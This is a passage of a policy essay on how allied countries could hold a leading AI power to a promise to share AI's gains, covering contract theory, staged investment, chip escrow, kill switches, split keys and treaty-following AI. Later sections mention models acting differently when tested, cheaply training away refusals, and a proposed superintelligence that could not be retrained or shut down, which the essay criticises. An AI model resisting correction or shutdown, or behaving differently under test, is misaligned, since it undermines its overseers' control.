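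An AI treaty would have far larger gaps. MacAskill's draft promises countries in good standing "a fair share of newly-valuable resources", but nobody in 2026 can list those resources, let alone agree on a fair share of them. In Hart's theory, whoever owns an asset decides how to use it wherever the contract is silent. The joint organisation would own the models, but the United States could win any ordinary vote alone and would therefore settle most of the questions the treaty missed.

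In Hart's account, the power plant's owner foresees the danger and may build halfway between several mines, which raises transport costs but lets the plant change suppliers. An ally could likewise keep its machines suitable for other customers, even if a design tailored to the project would work better. The plant's owner could also buy the mine, but then the mine's manager would have less reason to look for improvements, since the buyer could take much of the benefit. An American laboratory might object to allied control for the same reason.

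### When the money is in the ground

Raymond Vernon described the best-known version of this problem in *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971), a book about multinational companies and the countries that host them. *From the Obsolescing Bargain to the Political Bargaining Model* (Eden, Lenway and Schuler, 2004) sets out his argument. A mining company can choose among several countries and knows how to extract the ore, so the host government offers it generous terms. Once the company has sunk its shafts, it can't move them. The government sees large profits leaving the country, and local firms may by then have learned enough to run the mine. The government then asks for higher taxes or takes the mine. Vernon called this the *obsolescing bargain*. He summed up the host's attitude as "What have you done for me lately?" in a later book, which is reviewed in *The realist adjusts the sails* (Eden, 2000).

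Oil-producing countries renegotiated in this way during the 2000s. *The Uproar Surrounding Petroleum Contract Renegotiations* (Kahale, 2010) reports that the government's take changed in every case. The countries included Canada as well as Venezuela and Algeria, so good courts and a stable democracy did not rule out renegotiation.

In an AI coalition, the ally would be in the mining company's position, with its money sunk in data centres in Texas, and the leader would be in the host's. The comparison is less discouraging than it sounds, because many of the bargains researchers studied never obsolesced. Eden and colleagues report that manufacturers, especially in high technology, mostly kept their terms, helped by a steady supply of new technology. When Chile nationalised its copper mines in 1971, the American company Kennecott had allies inside and outside the country and recovered nearly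 the full value of its investment. Anaconda, also American, had built no alliances in Chile and received no compensation. In Canada, foreign oil companies defeated a national energy programme by moving their rigs abroad, cancelling investments and enlisting the US government.

An ally could copy some of this. ASML's machines keep improving, so a leader that broke its word would lose access to the next generation of them. A country that had contributed only cash would be closer to Anaconda's position. Neither kind of ally could call on a government stronger than the American one, though both might find support among American companies and investors.

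### Settling the terms after AGI

The draft treaty that Forethought published requires members to replace its interim terms within five years of developing AGI, or in 2045 if that comes sooner. Members could agree on new terms earlier, but the United States would have little reason to hurry if it expected its position to improve.

The five years might also start late. The draft defines AGI as AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people at any level of expertise, which MacAskill calls a much higher bar than some people use. Read literally, this definition would exclude AI that had taken over AI research but still cost more than a plumber, so the leader might have years of automated research behind it before the five years began. If necessary, an expert committee would decide when AI had met the definition, but the draft does not specify who would appoint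 the committee.

Members would therefore bargain after one of them had gained the lead, the reverse of what happened with Intelsat. On the earlier assumptions, if the loss that members could impose fell from 60 a year to 10 before the talks, the payment they could secure would fall from 54 to 9.

The draft also doesn't say what happens if the talks fail. If the interim terms continued, members would at least keep their claim to 48% of the profit. If the treaty lapsed, the leader would keep the data centres on its soil and the others would have to ask for new terms. Members should prefer that the interim terms continue, and could write this into the treaty now.

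MacAskill wants to avoid locking in major decisions where possible, and people who have seen AGI will know much more about how to govern it. These are reasonable grounds for waiting to set rules on how to use AI, but much weaker grounds for waiting to divide the profit. A treaty could fix the percentages permanently and leave the rules open, which would keep the advantage of agreeing on the split before anyone knows the winner. But a leader that controls the rules could still vote to hold back the payouts.

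### Paying members as they contribute

Members would depend less on later talks if they received their returns as they went along. Suppose a member pays 10 at the start of each year for five years, and the leader promises it 12 for each payment. Under one agreement, the leader pays the whole 60 at the end of year five. Under another, it pays 12 at the end of each year. If the leader refuses to pay anything at the end of year five, the member loses 50 under the first agreement and 2 under the second.

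| | End-loaded | Year by year |
|---|---|---|
| Member has paid in | 50 | 50 |
| Member has received | 0 | 48 |
| Member's loss on what it paid in | 50 | 2 |
| Promised return that never arrives | 60 | 12 |

Yearly payments also give the leader less to gain by cheating, because it saves 60 by breaking the first agreement but only 12 by breaking the second. If the member could still impose a loss worth 30, the leader would break the first agreement but keep the second.

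But a project that takes in 10 and pays out 12 every year raises no money, so the leader would have no reason to invite the member. Early returns make sense mainly when they are worth more to the member than they cost the leader. Access to a model might be worth 12 a year to a hospital system and cost the project 3 in computing. The project would then keep 7 of every 10 the member paid in. Technical training and help with cyber defence might work the same way. Access would cost the leader much more if computing power were scarce.

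Early payment also mostly protects what the member put in, but members join the coalition for a share in gains that arrive later. If a member's stake would be worth 500 after AGI and the leader withheld it, the member would lose far more than the difference between the two columns in the table.

Hart mentions one remedy, an upfront payment to compensate the weaker side for the hold-up it expects. A member that saw an even chance of losing its 500 could ask for 250 at the start. An honest leader would then pay 750 in total, which it might resent. If the treaty instead treated the 250 as an advance on the later share, an honest leader would still pay 500 in total, and a dishonest one would already have paid half. But the leader would need the cash now, when it is trying to raise money for chips.

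Upfront payment works only for contributions that a contract can specify. In Hart's example, a coal mine can pay a power plant to build next door, but may not be able to ensure that the plant installs a boiler suited to that mine's coal. The United States could pay for twenty lithography machines and count them on arrival, but it could less easily check whether the Dutch had sent their best engineers. If the Dutch feared that the United States would break its promise, they might keep those engineers at home.

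### One stage at a time

Members can also pay their contributions in stages, with each payment depending on what the leader delivered after the last one. Equity is sold in stages in MacAskill's draft, so later buyers can see how the project has treated earlier ones. But the draft does not make any stage conditional on delivery, and a treaty meant to protect members should.

Stages offer less protection if they grow quickly. Suppose four training runs cost 10, 30, 90 and 270, or 400 in total. The other members could watch the leader behave well through three runs and still have two thirds of their money at risk in the fourth, which is also the run most likely to give it a decisive lead. They could pay for the last run in smaller installments, such as 27 a month for ten months. The leader would then need the other members for longer, though perhaps not for the whole ten months, since it could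 start using the first chips as soon as they arrived.

The two sides would also have to agree on what counts as delivery. If members are entitled to the model that each round pays for, the leader could hand over that model on time and keep a better one for itself. The members would release the next payment because the leader had kept its promise. A stricter treaty would entitle them to whatever the leader's own agencies were using. Members need that stricter term, but compliance with it would be much harder to check.

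Venture capital contracts shift control as well as money. Hart cites Kaplan and Strömberg's study of start-ups in information technology, software and telecommunications. The investor often gains control of the board if earnings or net worth fall below a set level. If the company does very well, the investor gives up most of its control.

An AI coalition would need the opposite rule. Venture capitalists mainly fear that a founder will keep a failing company alive, whereas coalition members fear what the leader will do if the project succeeds. Terms copied from venture capital would remove the members' control just as the leader gained the power to ignore them. A treaty could instead give members more voting power as the AI improved, for example by requiring their consent to new training runs once AI did half of the project's research. The United States might accept such a rule while the threshold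 seemed distant, but as it came closer, American officials would have a strong reason to dispute how it was measured.

The leader can fairly object that stages expose it to hold-up too. If each of eight partners could stop the next round, each could ask for something extra, and a project racing against China would not have time for eight negotiations a year. The leader would want members to commit their money in advance and release it automatically when the leader met agreed conditions. Both sides would then need to trust whoever checked the conditions.

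### Shares in an American company

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes a model that relies on property law instead of a new organisation. One or more companies, probably American, would develop AGI, and people, funds and governments around the world would buy their shares. The US government would regulate the companies but promise not to nationalise them, impose special punitive taxes or force foreigners to sell. Bostrom presents this as an option to compare with others and says he is not highly convinced of it.

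He argues that the US Constitution protects property better than it protects treaties, which Congress can override. The Fifth Amendment requires due process and fair compensation when the government takes property, and foreign shareholders can rely on it too. He contrasts this with the broken promises to Britain after 1945 and the 1868 Treaty of Fort Laramie, which guaranteed the Black Hills of South Dakota to the Sioux. After prospectors found gold there, the army seized the land.

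The Sioux case also shows that compensation can fail to make up for what was taken. The Supreme Court ruled in their favour in 1980, about a century after the seizure, and awarded $100 million. The Sioux have refused the money because they want the land, and the fund has grown to about $2 billion. A Japanese pension fund might be content with money for its shares, even if it came late. But if the Japanese government had invested to secure access to AI, it would want that access, much as the Sioux want the land.

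A government can take most of the value through tax, so outright seizure may be the least likely danger. Suppose foreigners own 40% of a company that makes $100 billion in profit.

| Tax on the profit | US government receives | American shareholders receive | Foreign shareholders receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21% | $21 billion | $47.4 billion | $31.6 billion |
| 70% | $70 billion | $18 billion | $12 billion |

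The higher tax moves $19.6 billion a year from foreigners to Americans without taking any shares. It resembles what the oil producers did, and a court would probably regard it as an ordinary tax. Bostrom wants the government to rule out special punitive taxes, but an agreement leaves open questions such as when a high tax becomes punitive. He concedes that other countries would be more likely to get favourable tax treatment from a treaty organisation than from an American company.

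Foreign owners could also lose value through dilution. Suppose the company is worth 1,000 and has 100 shares, of which foreigners hold 40, worth 400. If it sells 100 new shares to American buyers at 2 each, it will be worth 1,200 and have 200 shares. The foreigners' stake will fall from 40% to 20%, and their shares will be worth 240. A right to buy new shares in proportion to existing ones would prevent this, if the American government let foreigners use it. A US committee that reviews foreign investment can already block purchases, and the government can cap foreign ownership and restrict foreigners' votes and access to information.

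Foreign shareholders may have few votes anyway. Bostrom suggests several classes of share, with 1, 10 or 1,000 votes each, and would let the United States use the strongest class as a bargaining chip. With his illustrative numbers, the owner of one share with 1,000 votes would outvote the owners of 99 ordinary shares by about ten to one. Foreigners could then own almost the whole company and still be unable to make it pay a dividend. Hart says a promised share of profit may not satisfy an investor who can't force a dividend, since managers can reinvest the profit or pay it to themselves.

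Bostrom's best answer is that if rich and politically influential Americans own the same shares as foreigners, they will resist a seizure that would ruin them too, much as Kennecott's allies protected its investment. This should work fairly well against nationalisation, but less well against measures aimed only at foreigners, such as a tax on dividends sent abroad, a forced sale or an asset freeze. American law allows freezes in a national emergency, although courts have often reviewed them. Bostrom also admits that AGI companies could be more tempting targets than arms manufacturers, because they may earn enormous profits while employing few people.

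Investment treaties would add little. According to Eden, Vernon thought such treaties promised little and were easy to breach. Even so, an allied government would be sensible to hold some shares. It can buy them without negotiation, it can buy them in every leading company without guessing which will win, and they pay out in the years before anyone has a decisive lead. But Bostrom accepts that the United States may restrict foreign sales of the most capable AI, and a shareholder has no more right to use the product than anyone else.

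### What early sharing would cost

Early payment and staged delivery protect members best when the leader hands over something useful for building AI, but those transfers are also the most dangerous. Clare and colleagues warn that wider access to advanced systems could help people develop biological weapons or carry out surveillance, and that having more developers could increase the pressure to neglect safety. Moving computing power away from the frontier could also slow progress there, which would delay the gains members hoped to share. Defensive uses, such as cybersecurity and detecting new pandemics, probably carry less risk.

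A leader could refuse on these grounds, sincerely or not. It would also worry about theft by rivals, since a model held in nine countries gives Chinese intelligence nine places to steal it from. Members, for their part, could give up too much for what they did receive. Clare and colleagues note that people in more than 150 countries have downloaded open models and that prices for advanced ones are falling rapidly. An ally that accepted ordinary model access as its early return might give up part of its later share for something it could soon have bought cheaply.

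Early sharing might not prevent a decisive gap, even if the leader agreed to it. Money and model access only compensate the other members for falling behind. Suppose the best AI becomes twice as capable every year, and the leader gives the other members each model a year late. They stay at half the leader's level while deliveries continue. If the leader stops and they can't improve the last model themselves, they fall to a quarter of its level after one year and a sixteenth after three. If they have the chips and researchers to improve that model as fast as the leader improves its own, they stay at half.

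So members would need the means to continue the work alone, which is much more than most sharing proposals offer. MacAskill's draft bans outside training, so members could own frontier chips and still lack the experience to use them. A treaty could let their engineers work on every stage of training, and it could lift the ban if the leader stopped sharing. The United States would be most likely to agree while it still needed the other members' money and machines. Each year of shared work would then make it harder for any one member to pull far ahead.

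## Can hardware, escrow or the AI itself hold the leader to its promise?

A treaty can entitle members' engineers to work on every stage of training, but the leader still has to let them in. Several writers have looked for commitments that depend less on the leader's cooperation, such as property it would forfeit, switches that let its partners shut down its computers, and AI that refuses to break the agreement. Patell and Guest work out which of these commitments would convince America's adversaries that they would survive. Partners who expect a share of the gains have less at stake, but they also have to judge now what a much stronger country would do later.

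### Why a dishonest leader would send the same signals

A *costly signal* is a step whose cost makes a promise easier to believe. Patell and Guest distinguish four kinds by when the leader bears the cost and whether the cost depends on what the leader does later.

| Signal | When the leader pays | Example | Possible version in an AI coalition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, and only if it breaks the promise | A public pledge that it would be ashamed to abandon | A treaty that its own voters care about |
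| Sunk cost | Now, whatever it does later | Mobilising troops | Building a data centre for an ally |
| Instalment cost | Later, whatever it does | Maintaining a military base abroad | Running that data centre every year |
| Reducible cost | Now, but it recovers the cost by keeping the promise | A deposit | Chips that an ally may seize after a breach |

Suppose the leader would gain V by breaking its promise once it has the lead, and the signal costs it m. With a sunk or instalment cost, it ends up with V − m if it breaks the promise and −m if it keeps it. It pays m either way, so m has no effect on the choice, and the leader breaks the promise whenever V is positive. With tied hands or a refundable deposit, it gets V − m by breaking the promise and 0 by keeping it. It therefore keeps the promise if

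V ≤ m

Suppose the leader would gain 50 by breaking the promise. If it would also forfeit a deposit of 60, it would end up 10 worse off. Spending 20 on gestures of goodwill beforehand would not change its incentive, because that money is gone whether or not it keeps its word.

An aggressive leader has even more reason than an honest one to avoid trouble while its lead is growing, so it would match any sunk or instalment cost that an honest one would accept. A large deposit works by giving both kinds of leader a reason to behave well. It usually doesn't reveal which kind made it. In Patell and Guest's model, an adversary that doesn't believe the assurances starts a war at once, so a deposit reveals the leader's kind only if an aggressive leader would rather fight that war than hold a lead it could not use.

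Much of this also applies to partners. A leader raising money for its next system wants investors to trust it whether or not it intends to pay them, so generous early dividends are weak evidence that later ones will follow. A smaller penalty might be enough, as with damage to the leader's reputation. A breach is also easier to see, because members know when a payment hasn't arrived, whereas an adversary may never see the weapon that threatens it.

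But a promise not to attack only requires the leader to hold back, and a foreclosure guarantee could in principle make an attack impossible. To keep a promise to share, the leader has to act every year, and no device can make a government send a payment. A device can only make the leader worse off until it pays, for instance by stopping computers from running.

### Chips abroad as a deposit

In an escrow, an independent third party holds property and returns it once the owner has met agreed conditions. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could keep a large number of AI chips in another country, which could seize or destroy them if the United States broke the agreement. The United States could use the chips over the internet, so it could leave them there indefinitely. Patell and Guest point out that a fixed return date would not work, because a dishonest leader could behave until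 that date and then break its promise. The draft treaty MacAskill wrote for Forethought would create something similar, since half of the project's computing power would be on other founders' territory.

The deposit could deter the leader by itself only if it were worth as much to the leader as all the payments the leader could avoid. If the leader owes $48 billion a year and its discount factor is again 0.9, stopping for good saves it $480 billion, counting this year's payment. If its profits quadruple, the saving rises to $1.92 trillion, and a $480 billion deposit would cover only a quarter of that.

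A fixed number of chips held abroad would also matter less as the leader added more at home. Suppose 5 million of the leader's 10 million chips are abroad, and it doubles its total every year by adding chips at home. The chips abroad are 25% of the total after one year and about 6% after three. Patell and Guest suggest increasing the deposit as the American economy grows. A treaty could instead require half of all the leader's chips to stay abroad, but members would then need a reliable count of the chips at home.

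Before breaking the promise, the leader could move its most important work to American data centres. The hosts might notice their machines were idle, which would at least warn them. The leader could also take the chips back by force, though the host might destroy them first. Allies seem unlikely to fight over a share of the gains, but American troops are already in Germany, Japan and South Korea, all possible hosts.

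Seizing the chips would give the members some compensation, unlike most of the other mechanisms. But the chips would go to the host country, so New Zealand might get nothing if they were all in Germany. The members would need a separate agreement on dividing them, and good models to run on them. A host could also seize the chips in bad faith, such as during a tariff dispute. An escrow normally uses an outsider to prevent this, but few countries have both enough electricity for millions of AI chips and no stake in who controls them.

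### Who may pull the switch?

Data centres in the United States would need a different safeguard. MacAskill's proposal for Forethought would give the leaders of every founding country access to kill switches on all the project's data centres. In Forethought's newsletter, Davidson proposes that allies exchange chips for access. The allies could use such switches to destroy American data centres if the United States withdrew that access.

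That threat may be too drastic to believe. Suppose that if the allies pulled the switch, the leader would lose 500 and they would lose 100, because their own hospitals and companies use the same machines. The allies probably wouldn't pull it over a missing payment of 10, and the leader would know that.

In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) describe a more flexible device, a chip that works only while it holds a current operating licence digitally signed by a government. A treaty could let each group of countries block the others' licences, switching off much of their computing power. They don't expect anyone to do this regularly, but want countries that have fallen behind to have the bargaining power to press the leader to slow down or share its technology. Licences would also let members match the penalty to the offence.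 In the example, if members blocked 2% of licences, the leader would lose about 10 and the allies about 2.

The coalition could make the penalty automatic by renewing chip licences only when the leader's payment arrived. Patell and Guest find a precedent in the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran. Any party could report a serious breach to the UN Security Council, and the old sanctions would return unless the Council voted to continue sanctions relief. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure in 2025, but Russia and China refused to recognise the result. A chip without a valid licence would stop working whether or not anyone recognised the decision. It would also stop if a bank error delayed the payment, so the treaty would need a grace period.

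The leader might remove the switches, since it would control the buildings. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes a secure enclosure that permanently disables a chip before an attacker can get round its controls. If the enclosure could withstand a government with good laboratories and plenty of time, the leader would destroy its own chips by trying to remove the controls. Members would also have to act before the leader copied its models to other machines.

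Members could also misuse a kill switch, for example by threatening to shut down the project unless they received a larger share, and a hacker might steal its codes. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) warns that some commitment devices could be used for automated blackmail. MacAskill's note does not settle whether one country could use the switch alone. If it could, and each of the eight allies independently had a 1% chance each year of trying to misuse it, there would be about an 8% chance each year that at least one would try, without needing the others' agreement.

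| Allies who must act together | Chance of a wrongful shutdown in a year | Allies the leader must win over to disable the threat |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.7% | 8 |
| 2 | 0.27% | 7 |
| 4 | Less than one in a million | 5 |
| 8 | Practically zero | 1 |

Requiring two allies removes most of the danger, and the leader would still have to win over seven of the eight. The table's assumption that allies make mistakes independently is optimistic, because a flaw in shared software could let a hacker impersonate all of them.

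As another protection, Aarne and Petrie suggest letting a chip run if any one of several major states signs its licence, so that disabling it would require all of them to agree. But if the United States were one of those states, it could sign its own licences, and the allies would have no hold over it. Their rules for updating chips offer a better compromise. Each version would expire after, say, three months, but a majority could extend it, so one country could not shut down the whole system by withholding its consent. An AI coalition would have to count votes by country rather than by equity, because the United States would hold most of the equity.

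### Splitting the key to the model

Kill switches protect members only if the leader can't run the model elsewhere. MacAskill therefore suggests encrypting the model weights and dividing them among the nine founders, if that is technically feasible, so that nobody can unlock them unless two thirds of the founders agree.

A standard way to divide control is to split the encryption key. For example, the secret number 7 can be hidden in the line y = 7 + 3x. Three members each receive one point on the line: (1, 10), (2, 13) or (3, 16). Any two of them can draw the line and find the 7 where x is 0, but one point alone reveals nothing, because a line through it could have any secret. To require six members out of nine, the project would use a curve that takes six points to determine. The United States would then need five partners to unlock the model, and any four founders could keep it locked.

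A split key protects the model best while it is in storage. Running the model requires unlocking its weights, and whoever controls the building may then be able to copy them. If members unlock the model once and leave it running, they give up most of their control. They could require new permission every month, but this would work only if the chips reliably erased the unlocked copy, so the split key would again depend on secure hardware.

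The leader could also train another model. It would still have its engineers, their knowledge of how the first model worked, and at least half of the project's chips. A locked model therefore protects members only if replacing it, including the time lost, would cost the leader more than it would save by breaking the promise. If a replacement would cost $200 billion and breaking the promise would save $480 billion, the lock would not be enough.

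A piece of the key also wouldn't give a member any of the benefits. A member with one ninth of a key can't run the model to design a drug or protect its banks. It can only help stop others from running the model, and four members together could use that power to demand better terms for themselves.

### Rules built into the chips

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes adding a second processor to each AI chip to check how the chip is used, and sealing both in a tamper-proof enclosure. The processor could prove to other countries that the chip had followed the rules without revealing everything it had done. It could also enforce the rules, for instance by blocking the chip from training runs above an agreed size. The leader could not change those rules alone, because the processor would accept only updates that the other parties had signed.

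Each country would have to trust that nobody had hidden a way around the rules in the device's design. Aarne and Petrie suggest that two mistrustful blocs could each supply a processor, and the device would lock if their outputs disagreed. Inspectors would watch the factories and take some finished devices apart. If they tested one chip in every thousand, they would have a 63% chance of testing at least one from a batch of 1,000 doctored chips, but only about a 10% chance with a batch of 100. Testing would therefore help against a secret attempt to train a large model, which needs many chips, but would do little to prevent someone from stealing a model, since the thief may need to compromise only one device.

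This hardware comes closer than the other devices to making the leader share. Aarne and Petrie describe chips that will not run a new model until they confirm that particular countries have received it. Those countries would run the model privately on their own protected chips, but could not extract the weights or remove the safeguards. The leader could not take the model back. The hardware might also confirm that everyone had the same version, which would make it harder for the leader to keep a better one for itself.

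This still would not produce a dividend, and it would cover only models the leader ran on protected chips. Delivery is also hard to confirm without a trusted go-between. Aarne and Petrie think countries would more likely enforce sharing by other means, perhaps with a market price for access. A member that could rely on permanent access to each new model might reasonably accept that instead of some of the profit.

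The leader would also need a reason not to break out. Aarne and Petrie model two blocs that must each decide whether to keep an agreement or race for dominance. Suppose the present balance is worth 1 to each bloc, victory is worth 1.5, and defeat or catastrophe is worth nothing. If the bloc that defects first has a 75% chance of winning, it keeps the agreement when the risk of catastrophe is at least 11%, close to the 10% in their own calculation. If its victory is almost certain, the condition becomes

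1.5 × (1 − p) ≤ 1

where p is the risk of catastrophe. The risk would then have to be at least a third. An agreement that is stable between equals could therefore fail once one side was close to a decisive lead.

Aarne and Petrie generally prefer chips that only report violations, because the other side can respond at once by abandoning the agreement too. This suits the United States and China better than it suits an alliance. The Netherlands has no frontier AI programme to restart, so learning quickly that the United States has cheated would help it less. It has more reason to want chips that enforce the rules themselves. But the leader might find a flaw in those rules and then refuse to sign the update that fixed it, leaving everyone else bound. The leader could also go back to making ordinary chips. Allies that supply chipmaking machines could make the secure design a condition of sale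 while the leader still needed them.

Similar rules might let the leader share military protection. Patell and Guest discuss *active shields*, weapons that can fire only in response to an attack. If they worked, the United States could give Japan advanced missile defences without worrying that Japan would use them offensively. But either side might try to feed the weapon false evidence about whether an attack had begun. A weapon that stops working when it crosses a border would be harder to fool.

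### AI that refuses to break the treaty

The constraint could instead be built into how the AI behaves. *Treaty-Following AI*, a 2025 paper by Maas and Olasunkanmi, is partly a response to the worry that a state far ahead in AI could easily go back on a promise to share. It proposes AI agents (systems that can carry out long tasks with little supervision) that obey their government unless an order would breach a chosen treaty. Before acting, an agent would find the relevant clauses, interpret them and, if the text was unclear, consult the rulings of a designated tribunal. It would then estimate the chance of a breach and refuse if that chance exceeded an agreed limit.

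Suppose the treaty gives members 40% of the project's computing power, and an American official orders an AI agent to move all of it to a weapons laboratory. The agent would find the clause and refuse. The paper suggests that such agents could make promises to share AI's benefits "nearly irrevocable".

This seems too hopeful for payments, because an official could stop the money by hand. An agent that managed the project's accounts might refuse to approve other spending until it had paid the members, but the leader could replace it with a more obedient one. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) points out that a user can also defeat a commitment built into an agent's weights by shutting the agent down. Refusal would be a better safeguard against acts that the leader couldn't carry out without AI, such as breaking into thousands of foreign power stations at once.

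AI systems can already read treaties fairly well. Maas and Olasunkanmi describe an experiment in which AI-written arguments were entered anonymously in the 2025 Jessup moot court, a student competition in international law. The judges gave them average to superior marks, some nearly perfect, but found the legal analysis weaker than the organisation.

It is harder to know why an AI reached its conclusion. The legal scholars Ashley Deeks and Duncan Hollis found that models could describe the correct method for identifying a rule of customary international law but had not followed it. The models had instead searched the general literature, including reports by non-profit groups. Some models also behave differently when they recognise a test. *Mind The Gap* (2026) describes a technical gap in the proposal, which assumes that an AI can reflect on legal issues and decide to refuse an illegal action.

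An AI also couldn't make a vague treaty clear. In 1946 Truman held that "full and effective cooperation" did not oblige the United States to help build a British plant, and an AI might well have agreed with him. Members would have particular reason to doubt an AI's reading if an American company had trained it.

As a modest first step, Patell and Guest suggest that the United States write respect for other countries' sovereignty into its *model specifications*, the documents that set out how developers want their AI to behave, and require a public process for changing them. A determined government could still remove the rule, but the process might give allies some warning. Anyone with a model's weights can train away its refusals for little money, so a stronger guarantee would again need control over the hardware.

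### Secret systems and successors

None of these devices restrains an AI that the members don't know about. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, show how much it would take to rule one out. Their proposed agreement, led by the United States and China, would halt progress towards superintelligence. Governments would use intelligence agencies, electricity records, inspections and whistleblowers to find existing chips, and would track new ones from the factory. Nobody would be allowed to keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored facilities. Inspectors would at first need continuing physical access to the chips.

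Scher and colleagues' agreement treats any very large training run as a violation. A sharing coalition would carry out such runs itself, so its inspectors would have the harder job of telling an approved run from a secret one, perhaps in the same building. The leader could also run a stolen copy of the joint model on far fewer chips than training it required. The allies would have an advantage because they make much of the equipment and can keep records of where it goes.

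Even an AI that obeyed the treaty might help to build one that did not. Patell and Guest consider making each system refuse to work on a successor unless the successor had the same constraint. But if the constraint had a 95% chance of surviving each new generation, it would have about a 60% chance of surviving ten, and a self-improving AI might go through ten generations quickly. The leader could also use AI for ordinary research and later turn the results into weapons without the AI's help.

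Davidson suggests in Forethought's newsletter that a superintelligence built to refuse to crush middle powers could also ensure that they keep equal access to frontier AI. He acknowledges that the United States would have to be unable to retrain the AI, turn it off, build a stronger one or send soldiers to destroy its data centres. That would mean permanently handing military and political power to the AI. Davidson compares checking such an arrangement to predicting who would win a civil war. He thinks a gradual transfer of control is more realistic, with no clear point at which it becomes irreversible.

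A permanent constraint would sacrifice a lot of safety for a profit-sharing agreement, because developers could no longer change the AI's aims if they discovered that it was dangerous. Patell and Guest add that the same technology could lock in badly chosen or malicious principles. A safer design would let the members change the AI's aims together, for example with the consent of six of the nine founders. The leader might then find a way to remove the constraint, but the members could also correct a mistake.

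### What exists in 2026

Some of the parts are already in use, but the commitment devices themselves are still proposals.

| Component | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Data centres in allied countries | In use, but not as a deposit for a sharing agreement |
| Splitting a secret key among several holders | An established technique |
| Security processors and tamper-resistant parts | In commercial use, mostly for lower stakes |
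| Published model specifications | In use, though AI systems don't always follow them |
| Kill switches that foreign governments control | Proposal |
| Chips that enforce an international agreement | Proposal that builds on existing security parts |
| Agents that reliably follow a treaty | Proposal, with early tests of legal reasoning |
| A check that no secret AI system exists | Proposed methods, which need wide access to chips and buildings |

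Commercial security parts are a weak basis for a treaty between governments. Aarne and Petrie note that chipmakers rush to release new products and that buyers cannot easily judge how secure they are. Patell and Guest cite an estimate that the full hardware might take several years to develop, and *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* expects early versions to compromise on security. Treaty-following AI is no further along. Writing in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* in May 2026, O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues still described the broader idea of AI that obeys the law as a "plausibly desirable" form of technology.

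Politics may be a bigger obstacle than engineering. Patell and Guest think the United States is very unlikely to accept the stronger devices today, and that it is far from obvious it should, because it would be giving up part of its sovereignty. They were considering a possible war with a nuclear power. The United States would have less reason than that to accept a foreign kill switch if the aim were to reassure the Netherlands that it would receive its share of the gains, unless it needed Dutch machines badly enough. Depositing chips abroad would be a smaller concession, since the United States could keep using them as long as it kept its promise.
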